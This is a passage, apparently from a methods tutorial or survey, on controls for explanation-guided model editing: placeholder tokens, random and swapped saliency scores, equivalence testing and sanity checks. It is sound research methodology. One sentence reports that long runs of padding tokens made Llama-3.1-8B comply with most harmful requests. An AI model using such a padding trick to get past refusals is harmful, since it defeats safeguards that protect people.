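Promotion alone raises the margin from −1 to −0.1, and suppression alone raises it to −0.4, so neither partial edit corrects the verb, although the full edit does. Counting only corrected prompts would make both parts look useless.

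The promotion edit also raises "is", and the suppression edit also lowers "are". Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. They studied training methods that widen the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer. For DPO, the best-known of these methods, they show that one small step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

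preferred: C (‖g_p‖² − ⟨g_p, g_r⟩)

rejected: C (⟨g_p, g_r⟩ − ‖g_r‖²)

Here g_p and g_r are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and C is a positive constant. The preferred answer rises and the rejected one falls only if the inner product of the gradients is smaller than both of their squared lengths. Otherwise, both answers can rise or both can fall while the margin grows. In the running example, the squared lengths are 1.6 and 1.3 and the inner product is 0.7, so the full edit raises "are" and lowers "is". If the inner product were 1.4, the edit would raise "are" by 0.2 and "is" by 0.1.

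Subtracting the placeholder's logit z_n from z_t cancels any shift that all tokens share. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an edit that promotes z_t alone can raise it without making "are" more likely. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran into this problem when removing components from language models. Removing them shrinks the final hidden state, and the normalisation that follows then inflates all the logits together. In some of the models, the target's logit and its margin over the strongest competitor moved in opposite directions in up to 45% of cases.

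Oskin also looked for suppression in unedited models by comparing pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. The token that loses in one context still receives a net upward push in at least 95% of pairs. It loses because the winner's push is stronger, by a median of three to five logits. Removing eight of the components that promote the winner changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight that suppress the loser made it win in only 8% to 26%. An edit that strengthens what the model already does might therefore work mainly through promotion, although an edit can also add new suppression.

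Suppressing a concept can raise the logits of other words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the example of subtracting the direction for academic publishing from a model's output. This lowers the logits of words about publishing but raises those of words whose output vectors point the other way, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The experimenter should therefore check which word has the highest logit after a suppression edit.

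### What neutral means

The two parts always add up to the full edit, but the placeholder affects how large each part is. Let P be the change in the margin from promoting "are" alone, S the change from lowering "is" alone, and ν the change from promoting the placeholder alone. Then, to first order,

promotion part = P − ν

suppression part = S + ν

In the table above, P is 0.9, S is 0.6 and ν is 0, because the underscore raises both verbs equally. Suppose the experimenter uses "were" instead. Promoting this plural verb should raise "are" more than "is", so ν might be 0.5. The promotion part then falls to 0.4 and the suppression part rises to 1.1, although the full edit is the same.

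A placeholder is neutral for this test if ν is close to zero. ν depends on the token, the prompt, the two verbs and the edited layer, so no token is automatically neutral. The table lists common candidates and their drawbacks.

| Placeholder | As an output token | As an input token |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Many left-to-right models have no such token. | Only models trained to fill in masks have learned what it means. |
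| Padding | Models normally get no practice in predicting it. | It can disturb a model that normally ignores it. |
| End of text | Promoting it can cut answers short. | It can signal that a new document begins. |
| Underscore | It is common in code and in forms. | It can look like a blank to fill in. |
| Frequent function word | It competes with the verbs, so editing its logit may harm ordinary text. | It brings its own grammar into the sentence. |
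| Average embedding | Its logit is the average over the vocabulary, which gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones. | It matches no real token, so the model has never seen it. |

Using the average embedding as an output reference prevents any single word from determining the result. Oskin's contribution scores use this reference by subtracting the average output vector from the target's. The average doesn't have this advantage over a real token when used as an input.

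The mask token is arguably the most neutral placeholder for models that learned to use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses it as the baseline for Integrated Gradients in a model trained to fill in masked text, where it has come to represent missing information. The paper notes that left-to-right models have no trained equivalent, since they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

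Even a trained mask token is not always neutral. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares a model's outputs on inputs made entirely of mask tokens or padding tokens, where a neutral token should give an output close to zero. With 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. With a single token, the mask's output was 1.36, about as far from zero as padding's 1.40.

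In left-to-right models, special tokens can make the whole prompt abnormal. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replaced 10% to 50% of the words in film-review sentences and counted how many of the altered sentences the model scored as less likely than 99% of the originals. For an instruction-tuned Gemma-2b, the share was 93% to 99.8% with mask or "unknown" tokens, but 1.3% to 10.9% when another language model filled the gaps with fluent text. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on these reviews, it was below 3% with every kind of replacement. This may only be because fine-tuning had made the model worse at detecting odd text, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also suggest.

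Software normally makes the model ignore padding tokens. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, had models process them at the start of the prompt. Four or more padding tokens made Llama-2-7B's answers much worse but barely affected the Gemma models' answers. With fewer than 32 padding tokens, Llama-3.1-8B refused most harmful requests, but with 128 it complied with 77.5% of them. Masking one word is a much milder change, but an experimenter who masks most of a long prompt could run into the same problem.

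*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-text token as a baseline and describes it as neutral, but results from *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) cast doubt on this. Jang, Yang and Augenstein inserted meaningless tokens before the model's answer and found that more than 64 padding tokens severely reduced accuracy in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which did better with padding than with any other filler. Llama has no separate padding token and pads with the end-of-text token, so this token clearly affects its answers.

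Ordinary characters can also affect a model's performance. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Kimi K2's accuracy on a task that requires adding two recalled facts rose from 27.3% to 35.6% when 50 counting tokens were inserted between the question and the answer. The filler contained nothing about the question, but it gave the model more positions in which to compute. A placeholder control should therefore replace each token it removes from the prompt with exactly one placeholder token, so that the length stays the same.

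### How much the replacement matters

Three studies provide evidence on how much the choice of replacement changes a result. They replace activations or parts of a prompt, not an output token in an edit's objective, so their evidence about edits is only indirect.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing an activation. Deletion is the loss of the information that the activation carried. Spoofing is the effect of misleading information in the replacement, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that never occurred in training. They compare several replacements, most of which have a counterpart for words in a prompt:

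- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, like a zero vector in place of the embedding of "keys".
- Mean ablation uses the average activation over many inputs, like an average embedding.
- Resample ablation takes the activation from another random input, like replacing "keys" with a random noun.
- Counterfactual ablation takes it from a similar input without the relevant information. Replacing "keys" with "key" is close to this, but it adds the information that the subject is singular.
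- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage, which an optimiser has to find.

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all remove all the information an activation carries about the input. If zero, mean or resample ablation does more damage than optimal ablation, Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the usual replacements was therefore spoofing. By analogy, a large drop in the margin after masking "keys" need not mean that the model relied on "keys", because the placeholder itself may have disrupted the model.

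Oskin found that the choice of replacement matters much more in some tests than in others. The model was a 12-layer network with the architecture of GPT-2 small. One test removed the components that seemed responsible for a prediction, and the other kept only those components and replaced the rest.

| Replacement | Prediction changes when the components are removed | Prediction survives when only they are kept |
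|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

According to Oskin, zero does best in the second test because much of what the model writes at a position works against the predicted token. Setting everything else to zero removes this opposition, so the kept components look more sufficient than they are. This suggests that most placeholder tokens will give similar results when only "keys" is masked, but that the choice of token may matter when everything except "keys" is masked.

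The choice of replacement mattered much less when Oskin searched for a sufficient set separately under each one. The median set had 16 components when zeros filled the rest of the position and 18 when the rest carried the signal that the layers normally pass on. A set that fails with one replacement may therefore need only a few more components to succeed.

In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) condense an instruction into one vector and write it over the activation of a placeholder token in a shorter prompt. They chose the Unicode replacement character, which normally stands for an unreadable symbol, because it has few associations and always forms a single token. Other placeholders gave similar accuracy, and the position of the vector mattered more. But on Llama-3.1-8B the vector overwrites the placeholder's activation at layer 2, so most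 layers never process that activation. An edit has no such step, so the choice of placeholder could matter more.

Ardoin and colleagues also ran the prompts with the placeholder and no vector. Accuracy on the test prompts was 86.9% with the full instruction and still 34.0% with the placeholder, because the model could guess some of the tasks from the remaining text. In the running example, "The _ to the cabinet", the words "to the cabinet" likewise suggest a key or keys.

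### Checks before the experiment

An output placeholder should be a single token in the model's vocabulary, with a leading space if "are" and "is" have one. Its logit in the unedited model should be well below theirs on all the test prompts. Otherwise, the suppression edit may make the model output the placeholder.

The most direct check is to measure ν by promoting the placeholder alone, with the same weights and step size, and recording the change in the margin between "are" and "is". This takes one extra edit per placeholder. If ν is small compared with the full edit's effect, the split is informative. A second check is to add the effects of the two partial edits and compare the sum with the effect of the full edit. A large difference means the step is too big for the first-order split, and a smaller step size should reduce the difference.

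A model may prefer "is" to "are" even without information about the subject, so the margin for a prompt with a placeholder should not be expected to be zero. A better reference is the average margin over many random nouns, half singular and half plural. If "The _ to the cabinet" gives a margin close to this average, the underscore carries little information about number. The random nouns can also be used instead of the placeholder. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) includes a similar method, which fills each gap with words sampled from a language model and combines the predictions. The sampled words should not depend on the number of the removed noun.

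Because no single token is safe, the experimenter should choose at least three placeholders of different kinds before seeing the results, for example an underscore, the Unicode replacement character and the average over the vocabulary. Choosing the one that gives the clearest split after seeing the results would be another form of tuning. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly repeats its main experiments with average activations because zero is an arbitrary value.

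Researchers should report the promotion part for each placeholder. If three placeholders give 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 out of a total of 1.5, promotion accounts for more than half of the edit's effect with each of them. If they give 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1, the experiment does not settle whether promotion or suppression matters more.

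## Running all the controls together and reading the result

No published study seems to have run random saliency scores, swapped tokens and a neutral token in one explanation-guided editing experiment, so the three controls are not an established set. They are still worth running together because an edit with real scores can beat one with random scores but fail to reverse when the tokens are swapped, and an edit with worthless scores can reverse perfectly.

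### The closest published experiments

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, ran rough counterparts of all three controls. Their model, Minerva-7B, often accepts a false premise in a question, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" They selected 25 prompts on which the model accepted the falsehood even though the true token ranked among the top ten in its later layers. They read those layers with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how strongly an activation pushes towards each token in the vocabulary.

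The lens also gives every token a direction v, scaled to length 1. The edit removes the false token's direction from each activation h in layers 19 to 29:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

This edit uses no saliency scores, so the parallel is loose. The controls apply the same formula with other directions.

| Direction removed | Closest control in editing | Answers changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
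| False token | None (the real edit) | 22 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Random direction | Random-saliency | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Unrelated token | Placeholder | 3 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| True token | Swapped-target | 12 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Two people judged the results for the false token and the random direction without knowing which edit had produced each answer. The other two zeros come from an automatic search for the right answer. The real edit also made three answers worse.

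The contrast between 11 and 0 is large, but the controls match the real edit less closely than they seem to. Davide and Collovà gave the random vector the same length as the real one, but this does not equalise the edits, because the formula removes only the part of h that lies along v. In Minerva's 4,096-dimensional activations, that part is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length for a random direction. It is probably larger for the false token, because the prompt has just mentioned it.

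The true-token control could hardly have corrected any answers, because it usually keeps the model from naming the right one. Removing the true token's direction eliminated the true answer on 99 of 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly. Accuracy could not fall either, since all 25 answers were already wrong, so only the margin between the true and false tokens could show a reversal. Davide and Collovà nevertheless regard the control's 12 changed answers as comparable to the real edit's 22, and conclude that the real edit does not work merely by disturbing the model more.

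When the edit took its directions from the false token's own output vector, a simpler source than the lens, it restored the true token in 12 prompts by the automatic search, compared with 13 for the lens. The lens helped to find suitable prompts but was not necessary for the edit.

*Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) compared real scores with uniform, random and inverted ones, though in training rather than editing. The method replaces one step of a model's solution to a maths problem with padding tokens and measures how far the probability of the final answer drops. Tokens in steps with a larger drop get more weight in training. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

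| Weights | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 84.3% | 86.7% | 78.9% |
| Uniform | 83.4% | 85.6% | 78.2% |
| Random | 82.5% | 85.8% | 78.1% |
| Inverted | 81.9% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The real scores rank first and the inverted ones last on all three models, which is expected if the scores are informative. But most of the differences are around one point, and each figure is an average of only three runs. Khandoga and colleagues tested significance only between real and uniform weights, and the difference in final accuracy was significant for one model. The random weights also average 2.25, against 1 for the uniform weights, so the size of the updates may differ. Inverting the weights moves the emphasis to other tokens without changing the training goal, so it is not a swapped-target control.

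An, Park and colleagues (2026) report a much larger contrast in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*. Their method raises the logits of words typical of a desired style, using a table of word scores from labelled texts. In the controls, they changed only the table and kept the same decoding settings, random seed and number of samples. Shuffling the scores lowered accuracy on three reading levels by 28 to 46 points. When they aimed for elementary texts but used the table for advanced ones, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. These scores select the output words directly, so shuffling them was bound to lower accuracy. In an explanation-guided edit, the objective already specifies the target, so random scores can do much better.

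### The order of work

The experimenter should choose the outcome measures before running any edit. In the keys and cabinet example, these could be margin and accuracy on new sentences with plural subjects, accuracy on sentences with singular subjects, and the score on an unrelated test. The singular sentences are essential because they expose the shortcut Liu and colleagues found, in which an edit promotes its target regardless of the surrounding words.

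It also helps to name one main comparison in advance, usually real against random scores on one measure, because with several controls, measures and edit strengths, some differences will look significant by chance. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a steering experiment with six strengths in which both directions had 95% intervals excluding zero at one strength, but neither effect was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

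The next step is to build the matched conditions, which the experimenter can match on side effects as well as on the length of the update or the rise in the margin. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) compares edits against profanity at equal changes to the model's whole next-token distribution. At four levels of change, its edit lowered the probability of a profane word by 3.2 to 8.7 percentage points more than a simpler edit did. Every condition should also use the same prompts and random seeds. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) keeps these the same for three random sets of 26 internal features, matched to the real set by how often and how strongly they are active.

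Removing the explanation altogether is not a matched control. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) removes the saliency map from its weight editor, and the edited models then lose more of their general abilities. But the map sets parts of the update to zero, so removing it also makes the update larger. A random map with the same number of zeros would separate the effect of which parts are zeroed from the effect of the update's size.

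The next step is tuning on separate development prompts, with the same number of trials for the real, random and uniform scores. Vitenko tuned the strength and starting point separately for his steering direction and a rival direction, then fixed these settings before testing. His random directions, however, used the settings chosen for his steering direction. Swapped and placeholder edits used to split an effect into parts should keep the real edit's settings, because the split assumes that only the tokens have changed.

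The experimenter then runs the random condition at least 19 times. Cost often makes this difficult. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) uses five random draws in six configurations but only one for an expensive model. Using fewer test prompts would often leave enough budget for more draws, although each draw's result would be less precise.

The unedited model needs testing too, because random edits are not always neutral. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random changes made some larger Qwen models drift towards English. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a random direction lowered the rate of one event category by 6.6 points. Compared with the random direction, steering towards the category raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes are about +17.1 and −24.4 points, so the choice of baseline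 changes whether steering towards or away appears to work better.

Finally, the table that reports success should also report locality, because accuracy alone can hide an edit's side effects. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) ranks the tokens of a model's written rationale by their effect on its decision and resets the highest-ranked ones. This improved accuracy by 16.8 points over the mean of five random selections of equal size. The same resets also made the models follow wrong proposals 75% of the time, up from 30%.

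### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an experimenter edits a model to prefer "are" after prompts like "The keys to the cabinet". The experimenter measures success as accuracy on 1,000 held-out sentences with plural subjects, and locality as accuracy on 1,000 sentences with singular subjects, where "is" is correct. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Plural subjects | Singular subjects |
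|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 60% | 90% |
| Real scores | 82% | 87% |
| Random scores, mean of 20 draws | 75% | 79% |
| Uniform scores | 76% | 78% |
| Swapped tokens | 41% | 96% |
| Placeholder as alternative | 73% | 81% |

On plural subjects, the edit gains 22 points with the real scores and 15 with random scores. The remaining 7 points depend on the real scores, so the explanation accounts for about 32% of the gain. That is roughly half of the 65% share in the conversation-rating experiment by Shah and colleagues.

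None of the 20 random draws reaches 82%, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048, which is the smallest value 20 draws can give. The draws have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the real edit is 3.5 standard deviations above their mean, so more draws would probably lower p.

Uniform scores reach 76%, well within the usual range of the random draws, so spreading the edit unevenly at random makes little difference here. Someone who would otherwise edit without any explanation gains 6 points by using the real scores.

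Swapping the tokens lowers accuracy by 19 points, almost as much as the real edit raises it. The directional part of the effect is 20.5 percentage points and the non-directional part is 1.5, although the margin would be a better scale. The gain therefore comes almost entirely from promoting "are" over "is". This result provides little evidence about the scores, but running the random draws with swapped tokens would show whether the real scores also strengthen the push towards "is".

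With an underscore in place of "is", the edit reaches 73%, so 13 of the 22 points come without any penalty on "is". This result is close to the 75% for random scores only by coincidence, because the underscore control removes the alternative token, while the random-score control removes the explanation. The 13 and 15 points overlap, so their sum is not meaningful.

On sentences with singular subjects, accuracy falls by 3 points with real scores and by 11 with random ones. The 11-point fall cancels most of what random scores gain on plural subjects. Averaged over both kinds of sentence, accuracy is 75% before the edit, 77% with random scores and 84.5% with real ones. So 7.5 of the 9.5 points gained, or 79%, depend on the real scores, compared with 32% for plural subjects alone.

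### Why a non-significant difference is not a tie

If the experimenter in this example had stopped after five random draws, the real edit would probably still have led by about 7 points. But the lowest possible p-value would have been 1/6, so even this large difference would not have been significant.

Khandoga and colleagues call random weights "broadly neutral". On Qwen3-1.7B, the real weights finished 0.9 points above the uniform ones and the random weights 0.9 points below. They count the gain as an improvement but the equally large loss as roughly no effect. Judging by the reported spread between runs, the 95% interval for the effect of random weights is about −2.2 to +0.4 points, so random weights could be harmless or could lower the score by more than twice as much as the real weights raised it.

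*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) switches off internal features that seem to detect grammatical errors. One of its criteria is that, on correct sentences, the effect should stay within a small threshold and not differ significantly from the effect of switching off random features. The threshold is useful, but the significance condition is easiest to meet with few sentences, and with enough sentences even a trivial difference would violate it.

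An equivalence test avoids this problem. The experimenter chooses a margin δ beforehand, the largest difference too small to matter. The two edits count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies between −δ and +δ, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. A small or noisy experiment gives a wide interval, so it fails the test.

If only a loss matters, as with locality, it is enough to check the lower end of the interval. Vitenko set a tolerance of −2 percentage points before testing and called a method non-inferior if the lower end of its 95% interval stayed above it. On easy maths questions, his edit changed accuracy by −0.78 points, with an interval from −1.29 to −0.27. The loss is real, because the interval excludes zero, but it is within the tolerance. At half strength on harder questions, the estimate of −1.62 was also within the tolerance,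 but the interval reached −3.00, so the edit failed the non-inferiority test. In another test, the estimate was −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.2 to +2.7, which he describes as too wide to show equal accuracy.

The equivalence margin should depend on the size of the effect and on how large a difference would matter to a user. Suppose the explanation-guided edit gains 22 points. If an edit using random saliency scores is equivalent to it within a margin of 2 points, the explanation accounts for at most about a tenth of the gain. With a margin of 10 points, the explanation could account for nearly half. An experimenter who chooses the margin after seeing the results can make almost any two edits count as equivalent.

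The margin also determines how many test sentences the experiment needs. Suppose exactly one of the two edits is right on 10% of the sentences. The standard error of their difference in accuracy is then about √(0.10/n) for n sentences. With 1,000 sentences, this is 1 point, and the 90% interval is the observed difference ±1.6 points. The edits can pass with a margin of 2 points only if the observed difference is below about 0.4 points. With 4,000 sentences, the difference can be as large as 1.2 points. For random scores, the variation between draws widens the interval further.

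### Patterns and their readings

In the table below, "ties" means two conditions passed an equivalence test, and "beats" means the difference is larger than random draws would explain.

| Result | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Real beats random, and the swap reverses the effect. | The scores and the choice of tokens both contribute. | Compare real with uniform scores to find the practical gain. |
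| Random ties with real, but the swap reverses the effect. | Promoting the target is enough, and the scores add nothing measurable to success. | Compare locality, and reduce any overlap between the real and random selections. |
| Real beats random, but the swap does not reverse the effect. | The scores matter, but the gain does not depend on which token the edit promotes. | Measure the margin, and check whether the editor's signs cancel. |
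| The placeholder as alternative matches the real edit. | Penalising the alternative adds nothing measurable. | Try other placeholders, and promote each one alone. |
| Every condition harms locality equally. | The damage comes from the size, layer or number of steps. | Repeat all conditions with a smaller step. |
| Random ties with real on success but harms locality more. | The scores limit side effects without improving the correction. | Match the edits by their rise in the margin. |
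| Random beats real. | The scores favour the wrong places, or the settings suit random scores better. | Repeat the tuning, then try inverted scores. |
| No condition changes accuracy. | The edits may be too weak to change the model's first choice. | Compare the margins. |

When real scores beat random ones but the swap does not reverse the effect, the cause may be trivial, such as signs that cancel or accuracy that was already near zero. More interestingly, the edit may strengthen the subject's influence on the verb. Accuracy would then rise on both singular and plural sentences, whichever verb the edit was meant to promote. An edit that only favours one verb would raise accuracy on one kind of sentence and lower it on the other.

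A claim that the conditions harm locality equally also needs an equivalence test, and the experimenter should compare each condition with the unedited model as well as with the others. If the model loses 10 points on singular subjects after every edit, using the scores does not protect unrelated behaviour, even if the real edit is the most successful. A smaller step might then show a difference that the larger edits had hidden.

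## What a passed or failed control can and cannot show

In research on explanations, "sanity check" usually refers to a test that randomises the model and checks whether the explanation changes, as in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The random-saliency control instead randomises the explanation and checks whether the edit changes.

### Randomising the model instead of the scores

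A saliency map for an image classifier marks how much each pixel mattered. If the map explains what the network has learned, then destroying what it has learned should change the map. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. They also trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared the two networks' maps. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation for a scan stays the same after this change, it did not explain how the scan relates to the original diagnosis.

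Maps made from plain gradients differed a lot between trained and random weights. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients on their way back through the network, gave almost the same maps with both. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the ranking of pixels used the sign of the scores. After several blocks of layers had become random, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking by absolute score was still similar to the original. But the ranking by signed score lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. An image editor that uses the absolute values of these scores could therefore depend partly on the outlines in the picture instead of on the model.

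In an explanation-guided edit, the scores must depend on the model and the edit must depend on the scores. Randomising the model tests the first condition, and randomising the scores tests the second. Both conditions are necessary, because scores that don't depend on the model cannot explain it, and an edit that works equally well with any scores does not succeed because of the real ones. But passing these tests is not sufficient evidence that an explanation is useful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass both of the 2018 tests and still be uninformative for later tasks.

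In the running example, it is easy to invent scores that pass both kinds of test without explaining the error. Suppose the editor uses c_i, the amount by which an edit at position i raises the margin, as the saliency score, and divides each score by their sum. These scores come from the model's gradients, so they change when the model's weights do. The edit raises the margin by 2.76, from −1 to 1.76, and no shuffle can do better because the largest scores already fall on the positions with the largest c_i. But c_i measures how well an edit at a word works, which is different from how much the word made the model prefer "is".

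### The task can decide the verdict

A failed sanity check can also mislead. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images confounds the test. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a random network may respond to the digit too, because nothing else is there. The two maps then look alike, and the explanation method fails the check even if it is sound.

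Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where a trained network should respond to a different part of the picture than a random network. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half of the pictures, and the network had to detect the deletion. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The maps from guided backpropagation now differed clearly between trained and random networks, and for the trained network they highlighted the relevant photograph. Plain gradients did equally well, so the test no longer separated the two methods.

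This does not overturn the earlier result for guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs, where its maps did stay the same. The new evidence consists largely of example maps compared by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. But it does show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak a condition to help in choosing between methods.

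The result of a control can also differ between images and text. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) examines the last step of Integrated Gradients, which multiplies the accumulated gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. This factor does not depend on the model, and on images it carries the picture's outlines into the saliency map. On text, with a BERT model that classifies film reviews, the scores before and after randomisation had a median similarity close to zero, with or without the factor. This is probably because a token's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding dimensions, where the positive and negative parts largely cancel. The text result is reassuring for editors like GrAInS, which apply Integrated Gradients to text.

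A random-saliency control for an edit has the same weakness. On the two-word prompt "The keys", a random choice of one word picks the subject half the time, so random scores will do well even if the real scores are perfect. On a long sentence with several distracting nouns, the real scores might easily beat random ones. If the editor changes only the last feed-forward layer, where only the last position affects the prediction, the real and random scores will almost inevitably tie.

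### From a good edit to a true explanation

When an edit with real scores clearly beats the same edit with random ones, this does not prove that the scores have found the cause of the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a counterexample involving inference-time intervention (ITI), which makes a model more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of a few attention heads.

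ITI trains a small classifier, or probe, on each attention head's output to tell true answers from false ones. It selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, and adds to each a vector that points from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads on TruthfulQA, using a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. Editing the selected heads gave far higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

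But the control was not properly matched. ITI takes both its choice of heads and its vectors from the same activations. If a head's probe is poor, the difference between its two averages is probably mostly noise, so the random heads received worse vectors as well as a different location. To separate the two, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each location. Their edit has the form

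r_new = r + (a · o) Σ_{h∈H} W_h b_h

Here r is the unedited activation after the layer, o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, and W_h is the matrix through which head h contributes to r. H is the set of selected heads. The vector b_h gives the direction of the change through head h, and the product a · o sets the strength of that change for each input.

Training finds a and b with IPO, a method for teaching models to prefer one answer to another. For each question, IPO measures how much the edit has increased the log-probability of a true answer relative to a false one, and penalises the squared difference between this increase and a target of 1/(2τ). Wang and Veitch tried τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which gives targets from 5 down to 1.

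With these edits, the 16 probed heads did about as well as training across all the heads, which Wang and Veitch treat as full alignment of the model. The random sets, which had failed with ITI, often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched full alignment, and none of the five had a particularly accurate probe. If that sample is representative, about 200 heads in the model would each match full alignment. They conclude that a successful edit at some location is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

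This conclusion is a little too strong because, although the sum covers only the selected heads, a · o uses the outputs of every head in the layer. An edit at one random head can therefore still use information from the other 31. The experiment shows convincingly that writing through many different heads can make the model truthful, but it is weaker evidence about which heads carry the information. The probed heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of given answers instead of judging what the model writes.

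The probed heads are still the better choice for someone using ITI, because random heads do much worse with that editor. But the result does not support the further claim that truthfulness resides in those 16 heads. Wang and Veitch point out that "localisation" can be a very weak claim (an edit here changes the behaviour) or a very strong one (this location is the only one, or at least a necessary one). Beating random heads with one editor establishes little more than the weak claim.

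A similar warning applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers often take these features to be the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze the features' directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. These SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit changes one attribute of a thing without changing the others. Their scores were equivalent to those of fully trained SAEs. Apparently, some directions in a large enough random set work well enough for an edit, so a high RAVEL score cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

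### Where a fact sits and where to edit it

ROME chooses its layer with the help of causal tracing, which locates a fact by damaging the input and then repairing one part of the computation. The method adds noise to the subject of a prompt, so that the model no longer produces the right answer. It then restores the original hidden state at one token and layer and records how far the answer recovers:

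tracing effect = p(answer | noisy subject, restored state) − p(answer | noisy subject)

A large effect means that the restored state carries information about the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits work better in layers with large effects (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023). They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, edited each in nine different layers with ROME, and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

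At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. The average success rate was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation must be between the last layer and the rest, leaving little for tracing to predict. But the same conclusion held for success on paraphrases and for neighbouring facts, where a ceiling effect is less likely to be the cause. It also held for GPT-2 XL and a second dataset.

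Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and restoring the answer that the model gives to the noisy prompt. The closest match is Fact Forcing, in which the edit has to make the model give the right answer while the subject is still noisy, though nobody would want to make such an edit in practice. With ordinary fine-tuning as the editor, tracing explained about 3% more of the variation in this task than the layer alone, compared with at most 1.5% in the other tasks. The effect is statistically significant but small, and always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results. Since the other tasks had already varied the target and the direction of the edit, Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input.

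Later work mostly agrees, with exceptions. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. This is only one fact, but anyone editing a single layer would have to choose among the three. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that tracing predicted the best layers to edit in LLaDA but hardly at all in Dream. It also compared tracing with gradient-based attribution and with switching layers off. In Dream, both agreed almost perfectly with tracing (correlations of 0.98). Three quite different methods therefore agreed on where Dream recalls a fact, but that location was still a poor guide to where to edit it.

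### From a tie to a false explanation

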